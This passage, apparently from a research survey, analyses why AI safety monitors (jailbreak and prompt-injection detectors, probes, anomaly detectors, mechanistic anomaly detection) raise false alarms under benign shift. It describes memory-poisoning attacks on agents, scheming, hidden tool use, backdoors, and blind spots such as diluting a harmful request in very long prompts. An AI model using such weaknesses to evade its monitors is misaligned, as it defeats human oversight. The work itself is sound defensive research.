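If the tail of the harmless scores falls off exponentially, a given rise in scores multiplies false alarms by the same factor at every false-positive budget. If the tail is heavier than that, the factor shrinks towards 1 as the budget gets stricter. An operator therefore can't assume that the factor measured at a 5% budget also holds at 0.1%.

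A shift in only part of the traffic can also raise the FPR. If a detector's threshold is set for an FPR of 0.1% and 5% of harmless requests start to come from users whose scores are one standard deviation higher, the FPR on those users' requests is about 1.8%. The overall FPR becomes 0.95 · 0.1% + 0.05 · 1.8%, or about 0.19%, which is nearly double the budget. The new users account for about half of the false alarms.

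### Why ranking measures do not show it

AUROC, partial AUROC, log-space AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR depend only on how a monitor ranks harmless and harmful cases. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change any of these measures, but it does change which cases exceed a fixed threshold.

Attack scores may rise too, depending on what the monitor responds to. A monitor that gives higher scores to requests in an unfamiliar language may do so whether the requests are harmless or harmful. The next table compares that case with one in which only the scores of harmless requests rise.

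| Measure | Before the shift | All scores rise by 1 | Only harmless scores rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.921 |
| TPR at a true FPR of 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| FPR at the old threshold | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| TPR at the old threshold | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

When all scores rise, an evaluator could collect fresh data, recompute every ranking measure and find nothing wrong. The TPR at the old threshold improves from 0.75 to 0.95. The only sign of the problem is the rise in the realized FPR from 1% to 9.2%.

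When only harmless scores rise, the ranking measures get worse only if the evaluator computes them on the new traffic. Benchmark results from before the shift stay at 0.983 and 0.75. Replacing AUROC with TPR at a fixed FPR, which earlier sections recommend for other reasons, doesn't help here. The evaluator picks a new threshold for each data set, so the measure describes a monitor whose threshold is always right.

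Precision and expected cost depend on the threshold in use, so recomputing them from the false alarms on current traffic would reveal the problem. If the evaluator computes them from an FPR measured last year, they are as out of date as the AUROC.

A benign shift can also lower scores. If harmless and attack scores both fall by 1, the FPR at the threshold set for a 1% FPR drops to about 0.04%, and the TPR drops from 0.75 to 0.37. Reviewers would see fewer alerts and have no reason to complain, even though the monitor would miss about 63% of attacks.

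### Misplaced thresholds and real overlap

The operator in the example can restore an FPR of 1% after either shift by raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33, but the effect on the TPR differs. If all scores rose together, the TPR returns to 0.75 and the monitor is as good as before, because only the threshold was wrong. If only harmless scores rose, the TPR falls to 0.37. On a service with ten attacks a day, the monitor would then catch fewer than four instead of seven or eight, and keeping the old catch rate would mean 92,000 false alarms a day. No threshold can separate the new harmless cases from attacks as well as before, because their scores are now closer to those of attacks.

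To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to plot a new ROC curve, using harmless cases from the new traffic and a set of attacks, and compare the whole curve with the old one. Attackers can write in the new language or format too, so comparing the new harmless cases with old-style attacks can overstate or understate the overlap the operator will face.

### From curated prompts to real users

The most thorough test of a threshold on new harmless traffic is the comparison of jailbreak detectors by Tehabsim and colleagues. Before settling on real users' prompts for calibration, they set thresholds for a 5% budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that real users sent to a chatbot, the same thresholds gave these rates:

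| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the twenty rates are above the 5% budget. Chance alone could explain rates up to about 9%, but sixteen are higher than that. On WildChat, nineteen of the twenty detector-model pairs also exceeded 5%, one of them by a single prompt in 500.

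The small size of the Dolly calibration set does not explain the rise in FPR. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small ToxicChat samples, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that the harmless examples they learned from included other Dolly prompts. Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. This can't be the full explanation, since the perplexity detector learned nothing from Dolly and its FPR still rose to between 12% and 17%.

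For HiddenDetect on Mistral, the FPR fell instead of rising, to 2.6%. The threshold set on Dolly was too strict for real users, and the detector caught an average of 3.7% of attacks, compared with 9.4% when the threshold was set on ToxicChat.

Thresholds transfer better between collections of real users' prompts than from curated prompts to real ones. Thresholds set on ToxicChat held up better on WildChat, and vice versa, than thresholds set on Dolly did on either, though neither transfer was exact. Karne, who had set thresholds on WildChat, set them again on harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of chatbot conversations, and reached the same conclusions. Calibrating on real conversations is therefore better than calibrating on curated prompts, but it does not replace calibrating on the service's own traffic.

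### Longer prompts

Longer prompts produced the largest increase in false alarms in any of these tests. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Gemini only on short prompts, and they also chose the thresholds on short prompts. They then made long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by adding related public code to ordinary coding requests from their short test set. The requests stayed the same, so the test comes close to isolating the effect of length.

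| How the probe combines its scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of any token, for each of 20 scoring heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| The same, with fewer heads and different training | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a short running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest weighted average over a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
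| Mean over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |

The first probe looks for the most suspicious token anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt gives it more chances to find one. If a long prompt behaved like k independent short ones, its false-positive rate would be

FPR on long prompts = 1 − (1 − FPR on short prompts)^k

A rise from 1.12% to 82.14% corresponds to a k of about 153, compared with about 14 for the running average. Averaging over neighbouring tokens makes it harder for one odd token to trigger an alarm. The probe with ten-token windows, which the team selected for further experiments, barely changed.

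Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt causes the opposite error, missed attacks. A harmful request of 500 tokens is less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the mean. On long prompts, the mean probe missed 99 attacks in 100, but its FPR fell, which would have reassured anyone who measured only false alarms.

The probe that flagged 82% of long harmless prompts and the one that flagged 0.5% had nearly the same false-positive rate on short prompts. The long prompts were synthetic, and real users' long documents may contain more or fewer suspicious passages than code repositories do. Even so, a service that starts accepting longer inputs should expect its old threshold to be wrong for them.

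### Specialist subjects

A monitor's overall FPR can be low because few users ask about the subjects it handles badly. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers for chemical-weapons content on chemistry questions from two public benchmarks for language models. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the MMLU questions, which are at school and university level, and 26.05% of the GPQA questions, which experts wrote to be hard even for graduate students. At the same thresholds, the system's FPR on single requests from WildChat was at most 5%.

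Most users don't send examination questions, so the evaluation also included 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On Anthropic's own traffic, the classifiers had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The increase was therefore about nine times as large for chemistry conversations as for traffic overall. If chemistry made up 1% of the traffic, it would contribute 0.034 of those 0.38 points, too little to notice in the total.

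The classifiers' scores for harmless and dangerous chemistry questions seem to overlap. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes, with each threshold set to give the same robustness to attacks, the larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the harmless questions. A misplaced threshold would not produce this pattern. The smaller classifiers seem to have lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones.

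A change of subject can raise or lower a detector's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. One detector, a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in a text, flagged 5.1% of harmless cases in its ordinary test set. On specialist text it had never seen, its false-positive rate was 0% for medicine, 0.4% for code, 1.2% for finance and 25.2% for law. The legal texts came from the European Court of Human Rights. The detector still caught 97% of attacks phrased in legal language, so measuring recall alone would not have revealed the rise in false alarms.

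DistilBERT, a small neural language model that Shire and Kim trained for the same task, also flagged about 25% of the legal texts. That figure is an average over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the standard deviation across runs was 20 percentage points. Two copies of the detector trained on the same data could therefore flag very different shares of legal texts.

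### Changes of format

To test formatting in the same benchmark, Shire and Kim changed each of 333 harmless prompts in three ways. They wrapped it in JSON, a format software tools use to exchange data, padded it with surrounding text, or put an official-looking instruction in front of it. The three detectors they trained flagged 1.2% to 5.1% of harmless cases in the ordinary test set, but 78% to 81% of the reformatted prompts.

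Formatting caused only part of that jump. The 333 prompts came from a set of 1,472 harmless texts about security, system prompts and similar topics, which were already hard for these detectors to classify. The fairer comparison is with results on that set before reformatting.

| Detector | Harmless security-related text flagged | Similar text, reformatted |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 40.9% | 79.2% |
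| DistilBERT | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained by Shire and Kim | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.0% | 22.2% |

Moving from ordinary text to security-related text multiplied the false-positive rate by 8 to 31 in the three detectors with a comparable rate on ordinary text. Reformatting then roughly doubled the rate for most of the detectors. Nobody independently checked that the reformatted prompts were still harmless. Adding an official-looking instruction before a borderline text is the change most likely to have made a prompt harmful.

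Vocabulary alone explains many of the false alarms. Shire and Kim also tested a simple list of suspicious keywords and patterns. It flagged 23% of the harmless security-related texts but none of the harmless cases in the ordinary test set, where it caught only 3.5% of the attacks.

They then tried to remove the false alarms by moving the threshold. For each of their three detectors, they tested thresholds across the full range and kept those that gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set. Even at the best of these thresholds, the detectors flagged between 23% and 28% of the security-related texts from public collections. A rate of 10% would already be far more than most operators could accept. In one training run of DeBERTa-v3, 63% of the harmless security-related texts scored below 0.1, few scored in between, and 32% scored above 0.9, which means they were confidently misclassified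 as attacks.

Labelling errors can't account for this. A second annotator relabelled 200 of the texts without seeing the original labels or the detectors' outputs, and there was only one disagreement about whether a text was harmless. But the texts are a stress test, chosen for their subject, so the rates are weak evidence about a service whose users seldom discuss prompts or security. They would be closer to the rates on a programming forum or in a security team.

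### The shifts on one scale

These studies used different false-positive budgets, so their false-positive rates are hard to compare directly. The normal model from the start of the section gives a rough common scale. For each pair of rates, we can calculate how far the mean score of harmless inputs would have to rise to produce the change, then apply the same rise to a monitor with a budget of 0.1%.

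| Change in harmless traffic | FPR before | FPR after | Equivalent rise, in standard deviations | FPR at a 0.1% budget after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short to very long prompts, probe with ten-token windows (Kramár and colleagues) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Curated to real users, MTK (Tehabsim and colleagues) | 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.4% to 2.0% |
| General to legal text, logistic regression (Shire and Kim) | 5.1% | 25.2% | 1.0 | 1.7% |
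| Easier to harder chemistry (Sharma and colleagues) | 1.5% | 26.05% | 1.5 | 6% |
| Short to very long prompts, worst probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 3.2 | 55% |

The values in the last column are calculated, and nobody has measured them. The probe in the bottom row takes a maximum over tokens, so its scores certainly don't follow this model closely. Still, the table suggests that the one-standard-deviation rise in the worked example is realistic. It also suggests that even the mildest shift in the table, from short to very long prompts for the probe with ten-token windows, would roughly double the false alarms at a budget of 0.1%.

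### Harmless test cases unlike ordinary use

Sometimes the shift already exists when the evaluator writes up the results, because the harmless test cases never resembled the traffic the monitor is meant for. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) documents a case from his own work. The attacks plant instructions in the stored memory of an AI agent, which may later retrieve them and send data to the attacker. The detector reads the log of the agent's tool calls and relies mainly on whether the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends a message.

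The detector had an AUROC of 0.99 at separating successful attacks from failed ones. Both groups came from sessions with a poisoned memory, and when an attack failed, the agent often had not completed the pattern.

Agents often retrieve from memory and then send a message during ordinary work, such as when an assistant looks up a colleague's address and then writes to that colleague. A detector that flags this sequence will therefore flag harmless sessions too. In an experiment with 13 models and 4,160 sessions, Leong found false-positive rates of 24.7% to 57.6% on harmless tasks of this sort. The detector flagged every harmless session in which the agent retrieved before sending. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be genuine, or about 25 false alarms for each real one.

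Adding a check on the recipient did not solve the false-alarm problem. In a further test on 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders, a rule that flags messages to outside addresses flagged all of them, and requiring both the pattern and an outside recipient still flagged 45%. The detector's AUROC of 0.99 was correct, but it measured a distinction that no operator would need to make. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter, and now describes it as a precondition of the attack that does not indicate malice.

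Many evaluations could contain this mistake without anyone noticing, because it can't be detected from the score. Readers can look for it by checking where the harmless cases came from and whether they include people doing the legitimate version of what the attackers do.

### Recall bought with unmeasured false alarms

A threshold that is too low for the traffic raises more false alarms, but it also catches more attacks. If the evaluator reports recall without the false-positive rate on matching harmless cases, the low threshold makes the monitor look better.

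The jailbreak detectors show how large the effect can be. With its threshold set on Dolly, MTK on Llama 2 caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families, but it also flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on ToxicChat instead, the FPR fell to 5.4% and the mean TPR to 57.0%. For GradSafe on Mistral, the same change lowered the mean TPR from 75.4% to 35.0%. The attacks were identical, and only the harmless prompts used to set the threshold changed. Someone who tested MTK on Dolly alone would have correctly measured an FPR near 5% and a mean TPR of 96.5%, a combination it could not achieve on real traffic.

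Comparisons between monitors can mislead if each one runs at its own threshold. As Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, any monitor catches more by flagging more. They faced this problem when they asked whether monitors that read a model's activations catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. One of these monitors, Latent Guard, flags every request whose activations are closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. This rule sets no limit on false positives, so after a change in wording the monitor may flag almost any share of harmless requests.

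They compared the monitors with the model's own refusals, treating a refusal as a detection. They ran 15 open models on reworded harmful and harmless requests, counted how many harmless requests each model refused, and set every monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless requests. At this matched false-positive rate, monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while refusals caught 32%. Monitors that read the activations at the end of the user's request caught fewer than refusals did.

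The remaining gain of 12 percentage points needs some care as well. If a model refuses a share π̂ of harmful requests, and a monitor flags a share h_ref of those and a share h_ans of the ones the model answered, then

gain = (1 − π̂) · h_ans − π̂ · (1 − h_ref)

With the estimated refusal rate π̂ at 0.32, a monitor that flagged every refused request would also have to flag about 18% of the answered ones to flag 44% of all requests. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, so they counted some requests as answered when the model had refused them in other words. Part of the gain therefore came from this flaw in how they identified refusals.

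Comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate is fair, but it requires setting each monitor's threshold on the test cases themselves. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand, on other data, so the comparison doesn't show what false-positive rate that threshold would produce on reworded requests.

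## Why anomaly detectors flag harmless novelty

A new language or format can raise any monitor's false-positive rate, but anomaly detectors are especially prone to this because they score how unfamiliar an input is, regardless of whether it looks harmful.

### Mahalanobis distance, step by step

The developer runs a model on a set of normal cases and records its activations, so that each case becomes a list of numbers, x. Feng and colleagues use the last layer's activations at the final token of each safe training conversation. The developer then calculates the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely each number varies and how strongly the numbers rise and fall together. The score of a new case is

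d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose there are only two numbers per case, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. On a plot, the normal cases form a narrow ellipse from bottom left to top right. The matrices are

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = [2.78, −2.22; −2.22, 2.78]

For a case at (2, −2), multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives (10, −10). The dot product of that with (2, −2) is 40, so the Mahalanobis distance is √40, or 6.32. A case at (2, 2) is just as far from the mean on the plot, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 2.11 because the two numbers usually rise together.

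If the normal cases follow a Gaussian distribution, the share of them with a distance above t is e^(−t²/2). A maximum false-positive rate of 1% therefore gives a threshold of 3.03.

| Case | Position | Distance | Flagged at 3.03? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | (2, 2) | 2.11 | No |
| Harmless request in a new language | (2, −2) | 6.32 | Yes |
| New kind of attack | (−2, 2) | 6.32 | Yes |
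| Attack that resembles ordinary requests | (1, 1) | 1.05 | No |

The harmless request in a new language and the new kind of attack lie in opposite directions from the mean, but they get the same score because the formula discards direction. Subtracting one number from the other would separate them perfectly. However, the developer can't tell from the normal cases which direction is harmful, and needs at least one labelled attack for that.

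Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which makes the detector much more sensitive to small shifts. With k independent, normally distributed numbers, nearly all normal cases lie in a thin shell about √k from the mean. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) checked this on 10,000 harmless instructions, each represented by 1,024 numbers, and found that the distances closely followed the theoretical distribution.

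With 3,600 numbers, the typical distance is 60, and the threshold for a 1% FPR is about 61.6. If a benign shift moves every number by 0.3 standard deviations, the typical distance rises to about 62.6 and the detector flags about 91% of harmless cases. With a single number, the same shift would raise the FPR only from 1% to about 1.3%. Many small differences can therefore push almost all of a new group of users over the threshold.

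### Perplexity

To use perplexity as an anomaly score, Feng and colleagues train a language model to predict whole safe conversations, including the user's messages and the assistant's. For each token of a new conversation, the model gives the probability of that token after the preceding text. Perplexity over T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ ln pₜ), where pₜ is the probability of token t

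Like Mahalanobis distance, perplexity measures how unusual a case is but not why. If every token in a 100-token conversation has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.001 because the assistant is doing something unusual, the perplexity rises to 5.27. A harmless conversation in an unfamiliar style has the same perplexity if every token has a probability of about 0.19.

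The average also dilutes brief anomalies. If the same five improbable tokens appear in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the perplexity is only 4.11. Feng and colleagues saw this effect. Perplexity helped detect extremely flattering answers, where many tokens are improbable, but not an assistant's lies about using a software tool, where only a few are.

### Why distance cannot separate harm from novelty

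Whatever its formula, a score calculated only from harmless reference data can't establish which kinds of novelty are harmful. Suppose such a score is higher for a random case from one new group, A, than for a random case from another, B, 80% of the time. The detector's AUROC on these groups is 0.80 if A is harmful and B harmless, but 0.20 if the reverse is true. The reference data are the same either way, so the developer can't use them to determine which group is harmful. To separate harmful from harmless novelty, a detector needs information about harm from another source, either examples or an assumption.

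A common assumption is that harm is more unusual than anything harmless users do. *USAD* (2026), a method for detecting manipulated images, tolerates small harmless shifts on the assumption that harmful ones are larger. In one test, the harmless shift was new ordinary photographs in the same categories as the reference images, and the harmful shift was deliberately altered images. With the threshold set so that 1% of the harmless batches raised an alarm, each of the method's two statistics detected more than 99.5% of the altered batches. The assumption held in this test, but new photographs of familiar objects are a much smaller change than a new language.

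Ganguly and colleagues go further and treat a prompt as safe if it is typical of safe prompts. They argue that attackers have to depart from natural language to exploit a model, so a detector that has learned what safe prompts look like doesn't need a list of known attacks. Their detector, T3, compares each prompt with about 40,000 safe ones, using the prompt's nearest neighbours under three text-embedding models. When set to catch 95% of the harmful cases, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts on one hate-speech benchmark and 3.5% on another. The best competing method flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. They also report that T3, trained only on English text, works consistently in more than 14 languages.

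These results are weaker evidence about harmless novelty than they appear. In the harm benchmarks, the harmful cases came from the benchmark itself, but the safe cases came from a held-out part of the same collection as the reference data. A detector could therefore do well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. For example, if the harmful prompts are in another language and the safe ones are in English, it only has to recognise the language. Their test on OR-Bench, the collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, is more relevant, and they report 75% fewer mistaken refusals on it than with traditional methods.

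Ganguly and colleagues also count off-topic queries as cases to flag. This may be what the operator of a bank's customer-service assistant wants, since a request for a poem is unwanted there even if it is harmless. But almost no request is off-topic for a general-purpose assistant, so flagging unusual requests means flagging legitimate users.

Detectors can still flag harmless novelty when the reference data includes examples of known harm. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures the Mahalanobis distance of an input from both the average safe case and the average unsafe case, and marks the input as new if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. This separates unfamiliar inputs from both known attacks and known safe requests, but it doesn't show which unfamiliar inputs are harmful.

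### The MOOD benchmark

The case for using anomaly detectors anyway is that guard models miss kinds of harm absent from their training data. This is hard to test because existing guard models were trained on very large safety datasets. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set. They call the benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

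The seven kinds are:

- jailbreaks
- pretending that a tool exists or that a failed tool call succeeded
- using tools secretly, for instance to send a user's data elsewhere
- writing insecure code
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful aim
- extreme flattery
- subtly steering users into harming themselves or their interests

A language model checked the separation by judging whether each conversation had the property that defined a failure. It found the property in at least 92.8% of every harmful test set and usually in less than 1% of the training data, where most of its matches were mistakes.

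Feng and colleagues then combined the guard model with an anomaly detector by adding the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ · anomaly score

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't lower recall on familiar kinds of harm at a 1% FPR, so the choice didn't depend on the seven unforeseen failures. They set each threshold to give a 1% FPR on familiar safe conversations. The table shows the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

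| Monitor | Published mean recall | Mean over the seven new failures | Jailbreaks | Insecure code | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 31.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 38.1% | 64.7% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 39.2% | 70.0% | 0.6% | 97.8% |

The published mean includes an eighth test set of familiar harm, of which every monitor in the table caught about 91%. Leaving that set out lowers all the means but raises the gain from Mahalanobis distance only slightly, from 6.0 to 6.8 percentage points. Feng and colleagues found a gain for all six models they tried, ranging from 2.6 to 7.6 points on the published measure. Much of the gain came from jailbreaks and scheming, but the monitors still missed nearly all of the insecure code.

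The gain may disappear at lower FPRs. In a separate comparison by Feng and colleagues, adding Mahalanobis distance raised mean recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at an FPR of 2%, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. The threshold for 0.5% depends on about 11 of the 2,160 safe conversations, so neither recall figure at that rate is precise. Recall at an FPR of 1% also differs slightly between that comparison (43.1%) and the main results (44.8%). These results provide no evidence that the anomaly detector would catch anything extra at an FPR of 0.1%.

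Examples of harm also contributed to the result. The Mahalanobis detector used only safe conversations as reference data, but it measured distances in the activations of the guard model, which had been trained on labelled harm. When Feng and colleagues instead used the original Gemma model's activations at the same position, mean recall was 39.4%, barely above the guard model's 38.8%. They suggest that training the guard model to decide at the last token puts more safety-related information there.

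Training the guard model on other kinds of harm helped more than adding an anomaly detector. For each of the seven failures, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six. Mean recall on the unseen failure was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the monitor with Mahalanobis distance. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%. Some of the improvement came from similarities between the test sets, especially the two that involve tools, and recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more varied training data can't be relied on alone.

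### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms on harmless novelty, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe test conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4%, a higher rate than on any harmful test set, including the familiar one. Perplexity provided about 70% of the gain in recall but flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of anomaly score.

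The effect on a whole service depends on how common such traffic is. If 5% of harmless requests resembled the Swahili test and the rest resembled the familiar conversations, the overall FPR would be

0.95 · 1% + 0.05 · 98.4% = 5.87%

On a service with 1,000,000 requests a day, that is about 58,700 false alarms instead of 10,000, and 84% of them would come from Swahili speakers. If the monitor blocked flagged requests, these users would effectively lose the service.

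Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, still more than seven times the intended FPR, and mean recall stayed at 44.8%. The overall FPR in the example would fall to 1.33%. The added conversations widen the fitted covariance in the directions in which Swahili differs from English, so distances in those directions count for less, for harmful cases as well as harmless ones.

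Feng and colleagues conclude from this that developers can very easily remove harmless anomalies once they have checked them. Feng and colleagues also think extra false alarms may be worth accepting to catch a catastrophic failure. The size of the problem helps too, since an operator could hardly overlook a monitor that flags nearly everyone who writes in one language.

But someone has to notice each new population and confirm that its traffic is harmless. For Swahili, this takes either a reviewer who reads the language or an accurate enough translation. Smaller populations are harder to notice because they have little effect on the overall FPR. If one request in 10,000 came from the new population, flagging all of its requests would add only 0.01 percentage points. Attackers can also write in the new language, so adding flagged cases to the reference data without reading them could cause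 the detector to miss an attack.

One language is also a narrow test. All the Swahili conversations share an obvious property, and their content matches the familiar test set because they are translations of it. New subjects, tools and habits overlap and are rarely labeled. Twenty examples might be enough to represent a language but far too few to represent the work of every profession that starts using an assistant. The test also adds only one set of examples, whereas a large service would need to add many, and the effect on recall could accumulate.

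The guard model's perfect result on Swahili may only mean that it rarely responds to unfamiliar input. It also caught none of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code, and only 0.6% and 2.8% of those in the two tool-related sets. A monitor that rarely responds to unfamiliar input raises few false alarms on harmless novelty, but it also misses most harmful novelty. Testing whether the model understands Swahili or just fails to respond to it would require harmful conversations in Swahili, which MOOD doesn't include.

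### Unusual processes instead of unusual inputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid flagging harmless novelty by looking for outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal process. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 article from the Alignment Research Center, proposed this approach. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model internally represents as true when its output may be misleading.

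In the article's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief plans to replace it with a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. A detector of unusual outputs would miss the swap, but a method that could trace the reason for the prediction might catch it.

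In ARC's formulation, the developer finds the mechanism that explains how some property of a model's output varies on a trusted data set. For a new input, the method tests how much of the output the same mechanism explains. A model may process a strange input normally or an innocent-looking input abnormally. A harmless question in Swahili should therefore raise no alarm if the model answers it in its usual way.

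The mechanism is hard to define and find. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation at the time and thought it quite possible that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour would be infeasible. Unusual processes can also be harmless. A model might use a new method of reasoning only on difficult problems, and that method would look anomalous compared with a trusted set of easy problems.

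### Experiments with "quirky" models

The first tests on language models used much simpler substitutes for an explanation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In an addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Training eight base models on each of 12 such tasks gave 96 quirky models.

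The detector used a probe on every layer of a model, each trained to predict whether a statement was true. The probes' outputs for each question formed a list of numbers. The detector fitted a mean and covariance to the lists for Alice's easy questions and scored other questions by their Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. The test was whether this score separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The easy questions were the easiest quarter of each data set, and the hard ones were the hardest quarter.

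This test is much fairer than comparing Bob's hard questions with Alice's easy ones. Alice's hard questions are harmless but also differ from the reference data, so a detector that responded only to difficulty would do no better than chance. The mean AUROC over the tasks was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. With logistic regression probes, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on seven of the eleven tasks that Mallen and colleagues scored, but 0.83 on science questions and 0.78 on questions about who wrote a book.

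The name in the prompt may have made detection too easy. Every reference prompt contained "Alice", so the detector could succeed by noticing a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the original two names with 16 that go with correct answers and 16 that go with errors. The reference set used four of the names that go with correct answers, and the test used twelve new names of each kind, so a new name no longer meant an error. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, detection became harder or stayed equally hard on every task except modular addition.

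They tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the detectors for some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one statement implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |
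| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Some results were low because Llama never learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, which left little to detect. It did learn the difference on the populations and sentiment tasks, but the detectors were still close to chance.

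The science task shows the effect of a harmless change particularly clearly. More than 99% of the easy questions happened to have the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions would therefore score almost any correct answer to a hard question as unusual. This may be why the AUROC was near chance on both models. However, the detectors on Mistral did well on city populations despite a similar imbalance.

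Tasks that were difficult for one detector were usually difficult for the others. Across data sets and layers, AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for a nearest-neighbour method, and at 0.99 with those for a method that counts internal features absent from the reference data. The correlation was only 0.60 for detectors that estimate how much each part of the model affected its answer, but these detectors were worse overall. *MAD research update 2*, from EleutherAI, the non-profit behind both studies, calls the results on Llama discouraging. The activations for correct and erroneous behaviour were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, which explained much of the difference in detection.

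### Later work and the missing operating point

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer test for shared mechanisms that doesn't measure distances between activations. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records, after each one, how well the model still predicts its answers on a trusted set and its original output on the new input. If the new output depends on the same mechanism as the trusted answers, the two predictions should get better and worse together. A low correlation suggests a different mechanism.

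The tests mainly used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that a trigger in the input activates. Backdoors are a substitute for natural deception, which researchers can't reliably produce. For language models, the AUROC was 0.98 or more across backdoor types, even on models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that read activations.

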